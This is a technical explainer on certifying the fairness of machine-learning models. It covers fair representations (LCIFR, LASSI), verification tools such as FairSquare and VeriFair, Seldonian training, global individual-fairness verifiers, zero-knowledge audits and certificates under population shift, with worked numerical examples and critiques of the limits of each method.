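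The share of people who receive certificates also depends on how the lender trains the classifier. A neural network with two hidden layers, trained in the ordinary way on the Health representations, yielded certificates for only 34% of people. Training it to keep its decisions stable under small changes in z raised this to 70.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. For logistic regression, such training never raised the certified share by more than about 7 points. A lender indifferent to fairness can therefore waste much of the bureau's work by choosing a flexible model and training it in the usual way.

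Certification is fast for small networks. With 20 hidden neurons, a certificate took 0.28 to 1.23 seconds per person on average, depending on the dataset. With 200 hidden neurons and 200 coordinates in z, the exact calculation took 31.9 seconds per person on Adult under a rule that let only the numerical attributes vary. An approximation took 1.13 seconds and certified 91.4% of people, compared with 92.6% for the exact calculation.

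### What a missing certificate means

An applicant can lack a certificate even when the model gives all similar people the same decision, because the box usually contains points that don't correspond to any similar person. Suppose z has two coordinates, the applicant is at (0.40, 0.40), and all similar people lie on the line from (0.35, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.35). The box around the applicant has radius 0.05, and the lender approves people whose coordinates add up to more than 0.85. Everyone on the line has a sum of 0.80, so the lender refuses them all, but the check fails because the corner of the box at (0.45, 0.45) has a sum of 0.90. With 20 coordinates, there are many more such corners.

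The certified share is therefore a lower bound on the share of people whom the model treats fairly under the rule. With standard training on Health, the certified share was 24.7%, but the model may have treated some or all of the other 75.3% fairly too. Part of LCIFR's gain over standard training may therefore come from making fairness easier to prove.

Any useful model leaves some people without a certificate. If the rule treats incomes within 1,000 of each other as similar and a lender approves everyone above 40,000, an applicant with 40,200 can't be certified because some similar applicants are rejected. Suppose incomes follow a bell curve, the threshold is at the average, and the tolerance is 0.3 standard deviations. Almost 24% of applicants are then too close to the threshold to be certified. Moving the threshold only changes which people are affected. To pass for every possible applicant,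 a model would have to treat 40,000 and 41,000 alike, then 41,000 and 42,000, and so on, until it ignored income altogether.

### Who chooses the rule

In LCIFR the data regulator chooses the rule, so the certificate is only as good as that choice. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that even a careful regulator may unconsciously write biases into the rule, and that a model can satisfy individual fairness by treating everyone equally badly.

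A narrow rule can also make the certificate almost worthless. Suppose the rule treats two people as similar only if they match on everything except race. If the bureau deletes the race column, the encoder gives such people identical representations, so every radius is 0 and every lender passes without any special training. This includes the lender in the earlier example who decided by postcode and approved 90% of one group and 10% of the other, because changing an applicant's race on paper never changes its decision. Ruoss and colleagues tested rules of this kind, and LCIFR certified everyone in four datasets, 99.8% of people in Health and 51.1% in Law School. Deleting the columns that the rule allows to vary would have certified everyone in all six. The method is more useful for rules with a tolerance on numerical attributes or with conditions such as the one about ranks.

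Even with a good rule, the certificate depends on the bureau being honest. A dishonest bureau could report radii that are too small, and the lender couldn't notice because it has neither the rule nor the original record. Ruoss and colleagues say their approach fails in this case. A regulator with access to the encoder and the records could recompute a sample of the radii.

### Similar images

A rule about columns in a table doesn't work for photographs, because two pictures of the same person with lighter and darker skin differ in thousands of pixels, and no simple limit on pixel changes describes that difference. Image networks are also too large to certify with mixed-integer programs. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) presented LASSI, a method that addresses both problems.

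To define similarity, LASSI uses Glow, an image generator built as a normalizing flow, the type of invertible network described earlier. Glow turns each image into a list of numbers, its code, and can turn any code back into an image. For an attribute such as pale skin, the regulator averages the codes of images with the attribute and the codes of images without it, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction a. The images similar to x are those with the codes

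E(x) + t · a, for t from −1 to 1

where E(x) is the code of x. In code space this is a straight line, and decoding points along it gives pictures of a face whose skin gradually becomes lighter or darker. For several attributes at once, the regulator uses several directions.

A second network, R, turns the code into the representation. The bureau trains R much as in LCIFR, but with a simpler search for a similar image whose representation is distant. The bureau draws ten random points on the line and picks the one whose representation is furthest from that of the original image.

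### Certificates from random noise

LASSI replaces the mixed-integer programs with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to a model's input many times and summarises the outputs. Smoothing a classifier means taking the decision that comes up most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, there are two possible decisions, and the more common one has probability p. The smoothed decision then stays the same for every input within a distance of

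radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance here is ordinary straight-line distance. For a given p, the most fragile classifier is one with a flat boundary between its decisions. Moving the input a distance r towards that boundary lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below the radius. With σ = 2.5, the value Peychev and colleagues used in most of their experiments on faces, the radius is about 5.8 for p = 0.99 and 1.7 for p = 0.75. The formula holds regardless of the model's architecture, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, so it works for networks of any size.

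An encoder outputs a list of numbers, so there is no most common decision to take. The bureau instead uses center smoothing. It repeatedly adds noise to t, the position on the line of similar images, and computes the representation each time. It then finds a small ball that contains at least half of the results. The centre of this ball is the smoothed representation. The method also gives a distance d such that the smoothed representation of every similar image lies within d of the applicant's.

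The proof then has the same form as for LCIFR. If the lender's radius is larger than d, all similar images fall inside the region where the smoothed decision is constant. With d = 3, a lender whose classifier has p = 0.99 at the applicant's representation passes, and one with p = 0.75 does not.

Both parties estimate their numbers from random draws, so both can be wrong. Peychev and colleagues allowed an error probability of 1% for the encoder, with 10,000 draws, and 0.1% for the classifier, with 100,000. By the union bound, each certificate is correct with probability at least 98.9%. This probability covers only the random noise in the calculation, not how the bureau sampled its population. If the model treats an applicant's similar images differently, the procedure will wrongly issue a certificate in at most 1.1% of repetitions. Among 10,000 such applicants, up to 110 on average could receive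 a false certificate, and nobody would know which. To be 95% confident that all 10,000 certificates are correct, the two parties would have to limit their combined error probability to 0.0005% per applicant.

False certificates seem to be rarer than that in practice. Peychev and colleagues compared each certificate with the model's decisions at the two ends of the line. They tested 150 combinations of method, task and random start, with 312 images each, and found contradictions in only eight combinations, one image in each. This check can miss violations between the two ends.

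The certificate covers only the smoothed model, which, as *Position* (2025) explains, is a different classifier from the original. A lender that certifies the smoothed model and then makes decisions with the faster original has no guarantee. Using the original is tempting because smoothing is slow, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names the time needed for prediction and certification as the technique's main weakness. Peychev and colleagues needed up to 6 seconds per image and therefore tested only every 64th image in the test set. At that speed, a million images would take almost 70 days on one graphics processor.

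### Results on faces

The main experiments used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The first task was to predict whether the person is smiling. All figures are percentages.

| Attribute that may vary | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, LASSI | Certified, standard | Certified, LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 86.3 | 85.9 | 0.6 | 98.0 |
| Youth | 86.3 | 86.3 | 38.2 | 98.8 |
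| Heavy makeup | 86.3 | 85.6 | 0.4 | 91.3 |
| Pale skin, youth and blond hair | 86.2 | 85.5 | 0.0 | 86.5 |

Adding generated images to the training data, a common remedy for bias, raised the certified share for pale skin to only 12.2%. With larger images, LASSI's share for pale skin fell to 70.6%. On FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, LASSI certified 95.0% of people when the task was to predict whether someone is under 30, but 65.9% when the task was to predict which of nine age groups they belong to.

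The loss of accuracy appears small because standard training here also uses Glow's codes and smoothing. An ordinary image network that worked directly on the photographs recognised smiles with 90.9% accuracy. A lender or employer that would otherwise use such a network would lose about 5 points of accuracy.

The certified shares also exaggerate how unfair the standard model was. Only 0.6% of its decisions were certified for pale skin, but for 78.4% of the images, the decisions at both ends of the line agreed with the original one. The true share of fair decisions lies between these figures. For LASSI, it lies between 98.0% and 99.6%. LASSI therefore raised the certified share by 97 points but agreement at the two ends by only 21.

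### Dependence on the generative model

With LASSI, the regulator's rule includes a trained neural network, Glow. A line in Glow's code space may leave out images that people would consider similar. Moving along the line may also change more than the intended attribute. For example, if pale people in the training photographs are more often blond, making the skin paler may also lighten the hair.

The certified share depends heavily on how the direction is computed. Peychev and colleagues repeated the smiling experiment with directions from other published methods. For pale skin, the certified share of the standard model rose from 0.6% to 34.0% with a direction taken from a linear classifier, and to 89.0% with one designed to remove correlations with other attributes. The range of variation also differed between the methods, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the lender's model and its accuracy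 were practically the same in all three cases, so a regulator could make that model look almost entirely unproven or mostly fair by changing a technical detail of the rule. People can read LCIFR's rules and argue about them, but to judge a direction in Glow's code space they have to look at the images it produces.

CelebA has no pictures of the same person with different skin colours, so nobody can check the certificates against real counterparts. Peychev and colleagues therefore used a dataset of computer-generated shapes, in which each object appears at 15 known orientations. The task was to recognise the object's colour regardless of its orientation. LASSI certified 81.3% of the test images. For one image in 300, the model gave different answers at different orientations, and LASSI had certified none of the 15 versions of that object. The certificates therefore held for the actual rotated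 images, but rotating a simple shape is far easier to model than changing a person's skin colour or age.

### Later methods

Recent work often drops the division between bureau and lender. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) aim for a network that is fair to every possible applicant, not just those somebody has checked. They start with an untrained network whose outputs are nearly constant and use existing software for verifying complete models to prove that it is fair. During training, they sometimes replace a person's sensitive attribute with a random value, choosing the probability so that the updates favour no group on average. On Adult, 100 passes through the data took 122 seconds, compared with 497 for LCIFR.

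Their proof is weaker than this aim requires. The central theorem shows only that the network is *expected* to remain fair after an update. Actual updates vary around that expectation, and even a tiny difference can change the decision for someone close to the threshold. More importantly, their definition requires the same decision only for people who differ solely in the sensitive attribute, so a network that never receives the attribute satisfies it for every input without special training.

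In their tests on nine combinations of dataset and attribute, changing the attribute never changed a decision, and accuracy was close to that of ordinary training. In their comparison with LCIFR, they report that it treated 51.1% of Law School students fairly in tests, compared with 25.6% for ordinary training. Both figures are identical to the certified shares that Ruoss and colleagues published, which are lower bounds, so the comparison may set LCIFR's certified share against their own method's test results.

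Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use the structure of LCIFR's proof to repair a finished model. They treat the last layer as the classifier and everything before it as the encoder. First they retrain the encoder to shrink the box around each person's similar people. Then they solve a mixed-integer program for the smallest change to the last layer that gives everyone in the box the same decision. Because one party controls both the encoder and the classifier, it can adjust the classifier until the check succeeds, whereas the lender in LCIFR may find that its model fails the check.

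Ma and colleagues' tighter bounds also reduce the problem of empty corners in the box. In their example, the last layer computes the score 1 − 0.1·h₁ − 0.1·h₂ and approves people who score at least 0. Among the people similar to one applicant, the features h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 14, so the lowest score in the box is −1.8. But no similar person has a high value for both features, and the lowest real score is −0.6. If the two weights stay equal, they must shrink from 0.1 to about 0.036 for the whole box to be approved. The tighter bounds account for how both features depend on the original data, so the weights need to shrink only to 0.051. Weights of 0.0625 would be small enough to approve all the real people.

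The proof covers the 100 people in each dataset's repair set and everyone similar to them. For others, Ma and colleagues can report only measurements. Across nine combinations of dataset and attribute, the repair lowered the average share of people in the whole dataset who have a similar counterpart with the opposite decision from 10.56% to 0.43%. Accuracy fell by 2.27 points on average, and a repair took about 18 seconds. As with Zhang and Sun's definition, entering the same gender or race for everyone would remove these differences completely, though it might reduce accuracy more. This doesn't work for similarity rules with a tolerance, such as one that also lets weekly working hours differ by 1. For six rules of this kind, the repair lowered the average share from 6.68% to 0.52%.

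## Certifying the decisions of one finished model

A lender that has finished training a model can measure the model's decisions directly, without proving anything about an encoder or other classifiers. It runs the model on people whose data was not used in training, counts the approvals in each group, and adds a margin for sampling error.

### A bound from held-out people

Suppose the lender tests 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and the model approves 46% of the men and 40% of the women. The measured gap is 0.06. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, both measured approval rates lie within

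√( ln(4/δ) / (2n) )

of the true ones, where n is the number of people tested from each group. For δ = 0.05 this is 0.021. The two errors may point in opposite directions, so the lender adds 0.042 and certifies a gap of at most 0.102. If it treats the difference between the two rates as a single quantity, the margin falls to 0.024 and the certificate to 0.084.

That smaller margin is the same as the one for a representation with finitely many values. But the bureau adds it to the distance between the groups' representations, and the lender adds it to one model's gap, which is never larger than that distance. In the three-value example, a lender who accepts z₁ and z₃ could certify a gap of 0.024, while the bureau's bound for all lenders is about 0.22.

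The calculation works for any model but has four requirements. The first is to know the sensitive attribute of every person tested. A lender that guesses race from names and postcodes certifies only the gap between the guessed groups.

The test sample must also be fresh. If the lender tries 20 models on the same people and publishes the best result, it has to divide δ by 20, which raises the margin from 0.042 to 0.054. This correction assumes that the lender fixed all 20 models before seeing any results.

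The third requirement is that the model stays unchanged. Retraining the model or moving the approval threshold voids the certificate, because either can change who gets a loan. A lender that retrains every month and tests each version on 10,000 new people needs 120,000 people a year.

Finally, the people tested must resemble the people who will apply. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) argues that tests on randomly selected held-out data can mislead when those data do not reflect the true population. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) offers one remedy, a bound on the worst group disparity over all populations within a set Wasserstein distance of the data. This distance measures how far people's records would have to move to turn one population into another. The bound holds with high probability once the sample is large enough, but the lender still has to justify the distance it chose.

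### Checking a model against a description of the population

The lender can test a model on far more people than it has records for if it describes the population mathematically. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presented FairSquare, a tool that takes three inputs: the decision program, a small program that generates random applicants, and a fairness condition. A typical condition is that women's approval rate must be more than 85% of men's. FairSquare proves that the condition holds, proves that it fails, or reaches the time limit without an answer.

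FairSquare turns both programs into one logical formula. Applicants who are male and approved, for example, form a region in a space with one dimension for each random quantity. The probability that an applicant is male and approved is the weight of that region under the population's distribution. The tool gets a lower bound by adding up the weights of boxes that fit inside the region, and an upper bound from boxes outside it. It adds boxes until the bounds on the ratio show whether the model meets the fairness requirement.

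Albarghouthi and colleagues tested FairSquare on 13 programs that predict high or low income, each with three descriptions of the population, for a total of 39 problems. FairSquare solved 32 within its time limits, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. The programs were tiny, and the largest neural network had two hidden neurons. After 15 minutes on one linear classifier with six variables, FairSquare could show only that the ratio lay between 0.02 and 35.3.

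The answers depended on the description of the population. A decision tree with four conditions was fair when the description treated all attributes as independent, but unfair under both descriptions that included correlations. None of the trees used sex as an input, so they all had to be fair when attributes were independent. A lender could therefore get a favourable proof by leaving out the correlations that make postcode or occupation a proxy.

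*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) replaced the geometry with sampling. Its tool, VeriFair, takes the same three inputs and an allowed error probability. It runs the model on randomly generated applicants until it has enough evidence to answer "fair" or "unfair". An ordinary Hoeffding bound requires a sample size fixed in advance, so checking it again after every batch would create a multiple comparisons problem. VeriFair uses a slightly wider bound that holds at all sample sizes at once, so it can stop at any time.

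One example in the VeriFair paper is a hiring rule that accepts anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years of experience. In the population, experience follows a bell curve with an average of 15 years for men and 10 for women, and a standard deviation of five years for both. College rank follows a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, regardless of sex. The rule accepts about 97.8% of the men and 84.5% of the women. The ratio of the women's acceptance rate to the men's is 0.86, so the rule passes a test that requires at least 0.8. Yet it rejects 15.5% of the women and only 2.2% of the men, so women are rejected at about seven times the rate of men. VeriFair can check either comparison, but someone has to choose which one.

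VeriFair answered all 39 of the earlier problems in under 200 seconds each and was faster than FairSquare on 30 of them. Bastani and colleagues allowed an error probability of one in ten billion. The sample size depends on the error probability only through its logarithm, so with the simple Hoeffding bound above, going from 5% to one in ten billion takes only about 5.6 times as many samples.

The tool only runs the model, so the model's size matters little. Bastani and colleagues applied the tool to sketch-processing networks with about 16 million parameters. They tested whether one network, which recognises drawings of dogs, does so about as often for people outside the United States as for people inside. The test took about ten minutes and 28,000 generated drawings. The classifier failed because its recognition rate for people outside the United States was about 59% of the US rate, and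 the test required at least 85%.

VeriFair is slow when a model only just passes or fails. It took 84 hours when the required ratio was 60%, which is very close to the true value, and still had no answer after 96 hours when the required ratio was 59%.

The tiny error probability covers only sampling error, not errors in the description of the population. In the sketch experiment, one network generated the American dogs and another generated the rest. If the second network drew worse dogs, the classifier would look unfair even if it were fair. As with the density models for fair normalizing flows, any error in the description carries over into the computed gap. Bastani and colleagues point out that VeriFair can also run on real applicants as they arrive. This removes the error in the description, but an unfair model may be in use for some time before the tool detects it.

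Researchers also use sampling to certify large language models. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2024) draws random sets of prompts that differ only in a sensitive attribute, checks the answers for bias, and uses a confidence interval to bound the probability of an unbiased response. If 50 random sets produce no biased response, that probability is at least 94% with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts, and mistakes in judging which answers are biased can make it wrong.

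### Training that ends with a fairness test

A lender can build the held-out test into training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such procedures Seldonian algorithms, after a fictional character. The user states a measure of unfairness g, with g ≤ 0 meaning acceptable, and a maximum error probability δ. The procedure a, applied to random data D, must satisfy

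P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a single candidate model and the rest to test it. It returns the model if a confidence bound on g, computed with Hoeffding's inequality or a t-test, is at most 0, and otherwise returns no model. FRG applies the same scheme to encoders.

FRG's final test needs an adversary, which may be too weak. Testing a finished model avoids this problem because it directly measures that model's gap, which is the one that matters.

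Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. In a second experiment, the task was to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms satisfied all five, while two existing fairness methods each violated at least one.

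The drawback is that the algorithm may return nothing, even when the candidate model is acceptable. Suppose the threshold for the parity gap is 0.05, and the candidate has a true gap of 0.03 and approves about half of each group. With 5,000 test records per group, the margin is 0.024, so the candidate passes only if its measured gap is below about 0.026, which happens in about a third of runs. With 50,000 per group, it passes almost every time.

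*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) notes that an algorithm that never returns a model trivially meets the guarantee. It therefore also requires that the probability of finding a fair model, if one exists, approach 1 as the data grow. In the experiments of *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), Shifty, a training algorithm that includes a fairness test, returned no model in up to 5 of 10 runs at some settings. Shifty's reported averages cover only the runs in which it returned a model.

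If the procedure returns no model, the lender still has to decide about its applicants. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) suggests going back to the system already in use. That is sensible if the old system is acceptable, but the procedure doesn't test whether it is. A lender with a discriminatory scorecard could keep using it for years because no replacement has passed.

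*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) states that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else has trained. This is true of the full procedure, but a lender that buys a model can still run just the final test on it, which is the held-out certificate described above.

### Individual fairness for every possible applicant

A model with a small parity gap can still change its decision when an applicant's race is changed. LCIFR checks this for one applicant at a time, so its certificates do not cover new applicants. A global certificate covers every possible pair of similar applicants, including people who are not in any dataset.

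*Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) formulates the fairness check as an optimisation problem whose variables are two people, x and x′. The software looks for the pair with the largest difference in score, subject to a limit on how much each attribute may differ. The limit can be infinite for race and 0 for everything else. If the largest difference is small enough, the model is fair. Otherwise, the solution may be an actual pair of people whom the model treats differently.

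For example, one linear model predicted a high income for a white, married, 60-year-old man with a bachelor's degree who worked eight hours a week in a professional job. Changing his race to "other" reversed the prediction.

John and colleagues' method covered linear and kernel models but not neural networks. Verifying linear models took between 0.1 seconds and about four minutes, while one type of kernel model took 78 minutes on credit data with 20 attributes. Testing is a weak substitute for verification. In the experiments, a random test with 50,000 samples found no unfair pair in any of six credit models, but the verifier found unfair pairs in two of them.

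Some kernel models were unfair even though everyone's sensitive attribute was set to 0 in the training data. These models compare each applicant with the training examples, so an applicant whose attribute isn't 0 looks less similar to all of them. Removing the attribute from the data would have prevented this.

### Verifying neural networks

Neural networks are harder to certify because each ReLU neuron behaves in one of two ways, depending on whether its input is positive. With 50 neurons there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a global check needs two copies of the network, one for each of the two people being compared.

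*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) joins two copies of the model into one larger network that takes a pair of people and outputs 1 if their decisions differ. Existing software for checking a single network can then search for two similar people for whom the output is 1. Given enough time, it either finds such a pair or proves that there is none.

They also add a training penalty meant to make networks fairer. The penalty bounds the largest difference in score between any two people, similar or not, so it can reach 0 only if the network gives everyone the same score. It may still make a network fairer, but the lender has to run the verifier afterwards to check.

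*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) makes verification faster by dividing the possible applicants into smaller regions. Within a region, such as people aged 30 to 40 who work full time, many neurons always output 0. Fairify proves which ones do, removes them, and passes the smaller network to a solver. For each region it returns a proof, an unfair pair or "unknown". In tests on 25 networks from four sources, Fairify answered most queries within an hour, while the solver alone could not settle the question in days.

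If time runs short, Fairify also removes neurons that were nearly always inactive in simulations. The proof then covers only the smaller network, so the lender has to use that network for its decisions. A lender can also limit the fairness check to part of the population, for example salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week.

Both methods allow small differences in other attributes, such as income. This makes a global guarantee too strict because, as explained earlier, a model can meet it only by ignoring those attributes. Khedr and Shoukry therefore divide possible applicants into regions, one for each combination of categories, and report the share of regions that contain no unfair pair. But if the rule allows differences in income, a region can pass only if income never affects the decision there.

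### Bounding the score instead of the decision

Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by limiting the change in the score. They compute a bound on

δ_max = largest value of | f(x′) − f(x″) | over all pairs with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε

where f is the network's score between 0 and 1. Scores can then drift gradually from low incomes to high ones, as long as each small step changes them little.

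One certification method replaces each curved activation function with straight-line segments above and below it, which turns certification into a mixed-integer linear program. The solver gives a valid bound even if it stops early, but the bound is looser.

The distance d can also take proxies into account. In one version, the lender trains a model to predict the sensitive attribute from the other columns and finds the directions in the data that reveal it. Differences along those directions add nothing to d. Two people who differ only in features that reveal their sex are then identical under the rule, so deleting the column for sex is no longer enough to satisfy it.

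Benussi and colleagues compared three kinds of training on the Adult data: ordinary training without the sensitive columns; SenSR, an earlier method that searches for unfair pairs during training; and their own method, which finds those pairs with the solver. The table shows averages for ε = 0.2. The last column is the larger of two differences between groups, one in true positive rate and the other in false positive rate.

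| Training | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Bound on the change in score | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive columns removed | 83.1% | 71.8% | 0.848 | 0.663 |
| SenSR | 69.4% | 74.3% | 0.063 | 0.550 |
| Solver in training | 71.5% | 76.1% | 0.006 | 0.600 |

The solver lowered the bound more than 100-fold compared with ordinary training, but the equalized odds difference hardly changed. A network can therefore satisfy a strict individual fairness guarantee and still have very different error rates across groups.

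The bound of 0.006 also does not guarantee equal decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, two similar people with scores of 0.498 and 0.503 get different decisions. If all of a network's scores lay between 0.49 and 0.51, the bound could never exceed 0.02, even if the decisions were very unfair.

Checking a finished network is much faster than training one with the solver. Benussi and colleagues obtained informative bounds within three minutes for networks with two layers of up to 2,048 neurons each, although the bounds rose with network size. Training a network with two layers of 16 neurons on Adult took almost six hours with the solver and 22 seconds without it.

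Later researchers try to avoid the hardest searches. Zhang and Sun verify a network before training, because their results suggest that trained networks are harder to verify. Ma and colleagues prove that repairing a network with their tighter bounds, described earlier, never requires a larger change than repairing it with fixed ranges for the neurons.

### Adding noise to the input

A lender can also change the model so that the guarantee holds by construction. In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) add random noise to each applicant's record and use the probability of each decision as the output. For a wide family of distances D, they choose noise whose density at t is proportional to exp(−2·D(0, t)). The approval probabilities of any two people then differ by at most the distance between them, for a network of any size.

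Suppose a difference of 1,000 in income counts as a distance of 0.1, and the original model approves everyone above 40,000. With the matching noise, an applicant with 40,000 has a 50% chance of approval and one with 41,000 has about a 59% chance. The difference of 0.09 is within the limit of 0.1.

The lender must then decide each application at random, using the applicant's approval probability. Approving everyone whose probability exceeds 50% would restore the original cut-off. If the lender has no formula for the probabilities, it must also estimate them from many noisy copies of each record.

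Yeom and Fredrikson also ask under which distance an existing model is already fair. For a linear score, the tightest such distance in the family they consider is the sum of the differences in each attribute, each multiplied by the absolute value of that attribute's weight. A regulator can read those weights and judge whether, for example, ten years of age should count as much as 5,000 of income.

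### Fairness over a distribution

A global certificate also covers applicants who will never exist, such as a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023) give this example in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*. They instead certify the average unfairness for the people in a dataset and for every population within a Wasserstein distance γ of it.

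One method certifies the model's decisions around one person at a time. Everyone similar to that person lies in a box, and the method passes the box's upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions and gives a range that contains the scores of all similar people. The width of the range is an upper bound on the unfairness at that person.

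To cover other populations, the method allows people's records to move by an average of at most γ. It enlarges the boxes by a fixed total amount and looks for the allocation of that amount that gives the highest average unfairness, which avoids trying every possible move.

The result is a certificate only if the software finds the best allocation. Wicker and colleagues argue that it can because each person's bound rises steadily as the box grows, but that is not sufficient in general. Suppose two people share a budget of 1, and their bounds are a² and 0.9b² for shares a and b. Giving everything to the second person yields a total of 0.9, and any small change from there lowers it. Giving everything to the first person yields 1, so a search that stops at 0.9 would report too low a bound.

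The table shows their results for predicting employment from US census data, using a network with two layers of 256 neurons and γ = 0.1. The first certificate covers only the people in the data, and the second also covers nearby populations. The last three methods add one of their bounds to the training loss.

| Training | Accuracy | Certificate for the people in the data | Certificate for nearby populations |
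|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 74.3% | 0.247 | 0.639 |
| Bound for each person | 74.3% | 0.040 | 0.178 |
| Lower bound over populations | 73.8% | 0.025 | 0.091 |
| Upper bound over populations | 72.4% | 0.000 | 0.067 |

Ordinary training without the sensitive column reached 80.9% accuracy, but its certificate for nearby populations was 0.999, which is practically no guarantee. The strictest training was 8.5 percentage points less accurate.

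These certificates bound an average. A value of 0.067 would allow 6.7% of people to have similar counterparts with completely opposite scores, as long as the model gave everyone else the same score as their similar counterparts. The figures also come from a sample of 1,000 people. By Wicker and colleagues' formula, the sampling error with 95% confidence is about 0.043, so the last certificate in the table should be nearer 0.11.

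The method is much faster than training with a mixed-integer solver. Wicker and colleagues trained networks with up to 4,096 neurons in under an hour on a laptop. They state that global methods are limited to a few dozen neurons. This is fair for training, but Benussi and colleagues computed bounds for finished networks with thousands of neurons. Wicker and colleagues' bounds loosen as networks grow. The gap between their upper and lower bounds also grew to almost a factor of ten when they raised γ from 0.01 to 0.2.

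They also tested the certificates on real population shifts. They trained models on data from California, chose γ from the measured distances between states, and applied the models in other states. The unfairness bounds they computed for people there stayed below the certified worst case. A lender entering a new market would have to choose γ before it has any data from that market.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

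All these methods assume that the auditor can see the model, or at least trust the lender's answers. But a lender may refuse to reveal a model it considers a trade secret. If it only answers the auditor's test queries, it could use a fair model for the audit and a different one for its customers.

Cryptography can address both problems. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but it prevents the lender from later claiming to have used different ones. The lender then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the auditor verify that a stated calculation on the committed weights gave a stated result, without revealing anything else. With each loan decision, the lender can supply another proof that the decision came from the same model.

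*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi et al., 2023) introduced such a method for decision trees. The lender proves that it trained the tree under a fairness constraint, without showing the auditor the tree or the training data. The proof covers only the data the lender committed to, so a lender that invents suitable records can still produce a valid proof. An auditor can prevent this by supplying the test records after the lender commits to its model. The lender then proves how many people in each group the model approves, and the auditor adds the margin for 10,000 held-out people as before.

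*FairProof* (Yadav and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to neural networks and individual fairness. Each customer receives a decision and a proof of how far their record could change, under a stated rule, without changing the decision. The method uses no dataset, so the lender has none to falsify. But the lender has to repeat the calculation in cryptographic form for each customer, which is far slower than running the network and limits the method to small networks.

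## Certifying a model's error on a population with equal base rates

A held-out test bounds a model's parity gap in the population the lender sampled. At NeurIPS 2022, Kang and colleagues proposed a certificate that instead bounds the model's prediction error in populations where both groups repay at the same rate. They argued that earlier certificates covered representations but not the predictions of the complete model, which determine who gets a loan.

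Kang and colleagues chose equal base rates for two reasons. Data collection often introduces bias into historical records, and a model that has learned this bias can still score well on more records from the same source. They expect the model to do worse on a population where the groups have equal base rates. Equal base rates also remove the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds described earlier.

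### The certificate

Let P be the training population and Q another population. A certificate for the model M is any number at least as large as

max over Q of the average loss of M on Q, subject to H(P, Q) ≤ ρ and equal base rates in Q

If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. H is the Hellinger distance. For two populations divided into the same categories, with shares p_i and q_i, it is

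H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(p_i · q_i))

The distance is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.1, the probability of any event differs between them by at most about 0.14. The limit ρ is necessary because, as Lechner and colleagues showed, almost any model is badly unfair on some population.

Kang and colleagues consider two kinds of change. Under *sensitive shifting*, only the proportions of each combination of group and label change. For example, group B may have more repayers, but they resemble those in group B in the training population. Under *general shifting*, the people within each combination may change too.

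### Four cells and two unknowns

With two groups and two labels, the population splits into four cells. Let p_sy be the share of the training population in group s with label y, and E_sy the model's average loss in that cell. Under sensitive shifting, E_sy is the same in every Q. Equal base rates mean that group and label are independent, so each cell's share of Q is k_s · r_y, where k_s is the share of group s and r_y the share of label y. The problem becomes

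maximise Σ k_s · r_y · E_sy, subject to Σ √(p_sy · k_s · r_y) ≥ 1 − ρ²

The only unknowns are the share of group A and the share of repayers. The calculation uses nothing about the model except its four error rates, so the model's size doesn't matter.

Suppose the groups are equally large, 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay, and the model has these error rates:

| | Repayers, A | Non-repayers, A | Repayers, B | Non-repayers, B |
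|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training population | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of nearest population with equal base rates | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Error rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The error rate in the training population is 0.105. The nearest population with equal base rates has a quarter of its people in each cell, and its error rate is 0.1125. The square roots in the distance formula add up to 0.9949, so the distance between the two populations is √0.0051, or about 0.071.

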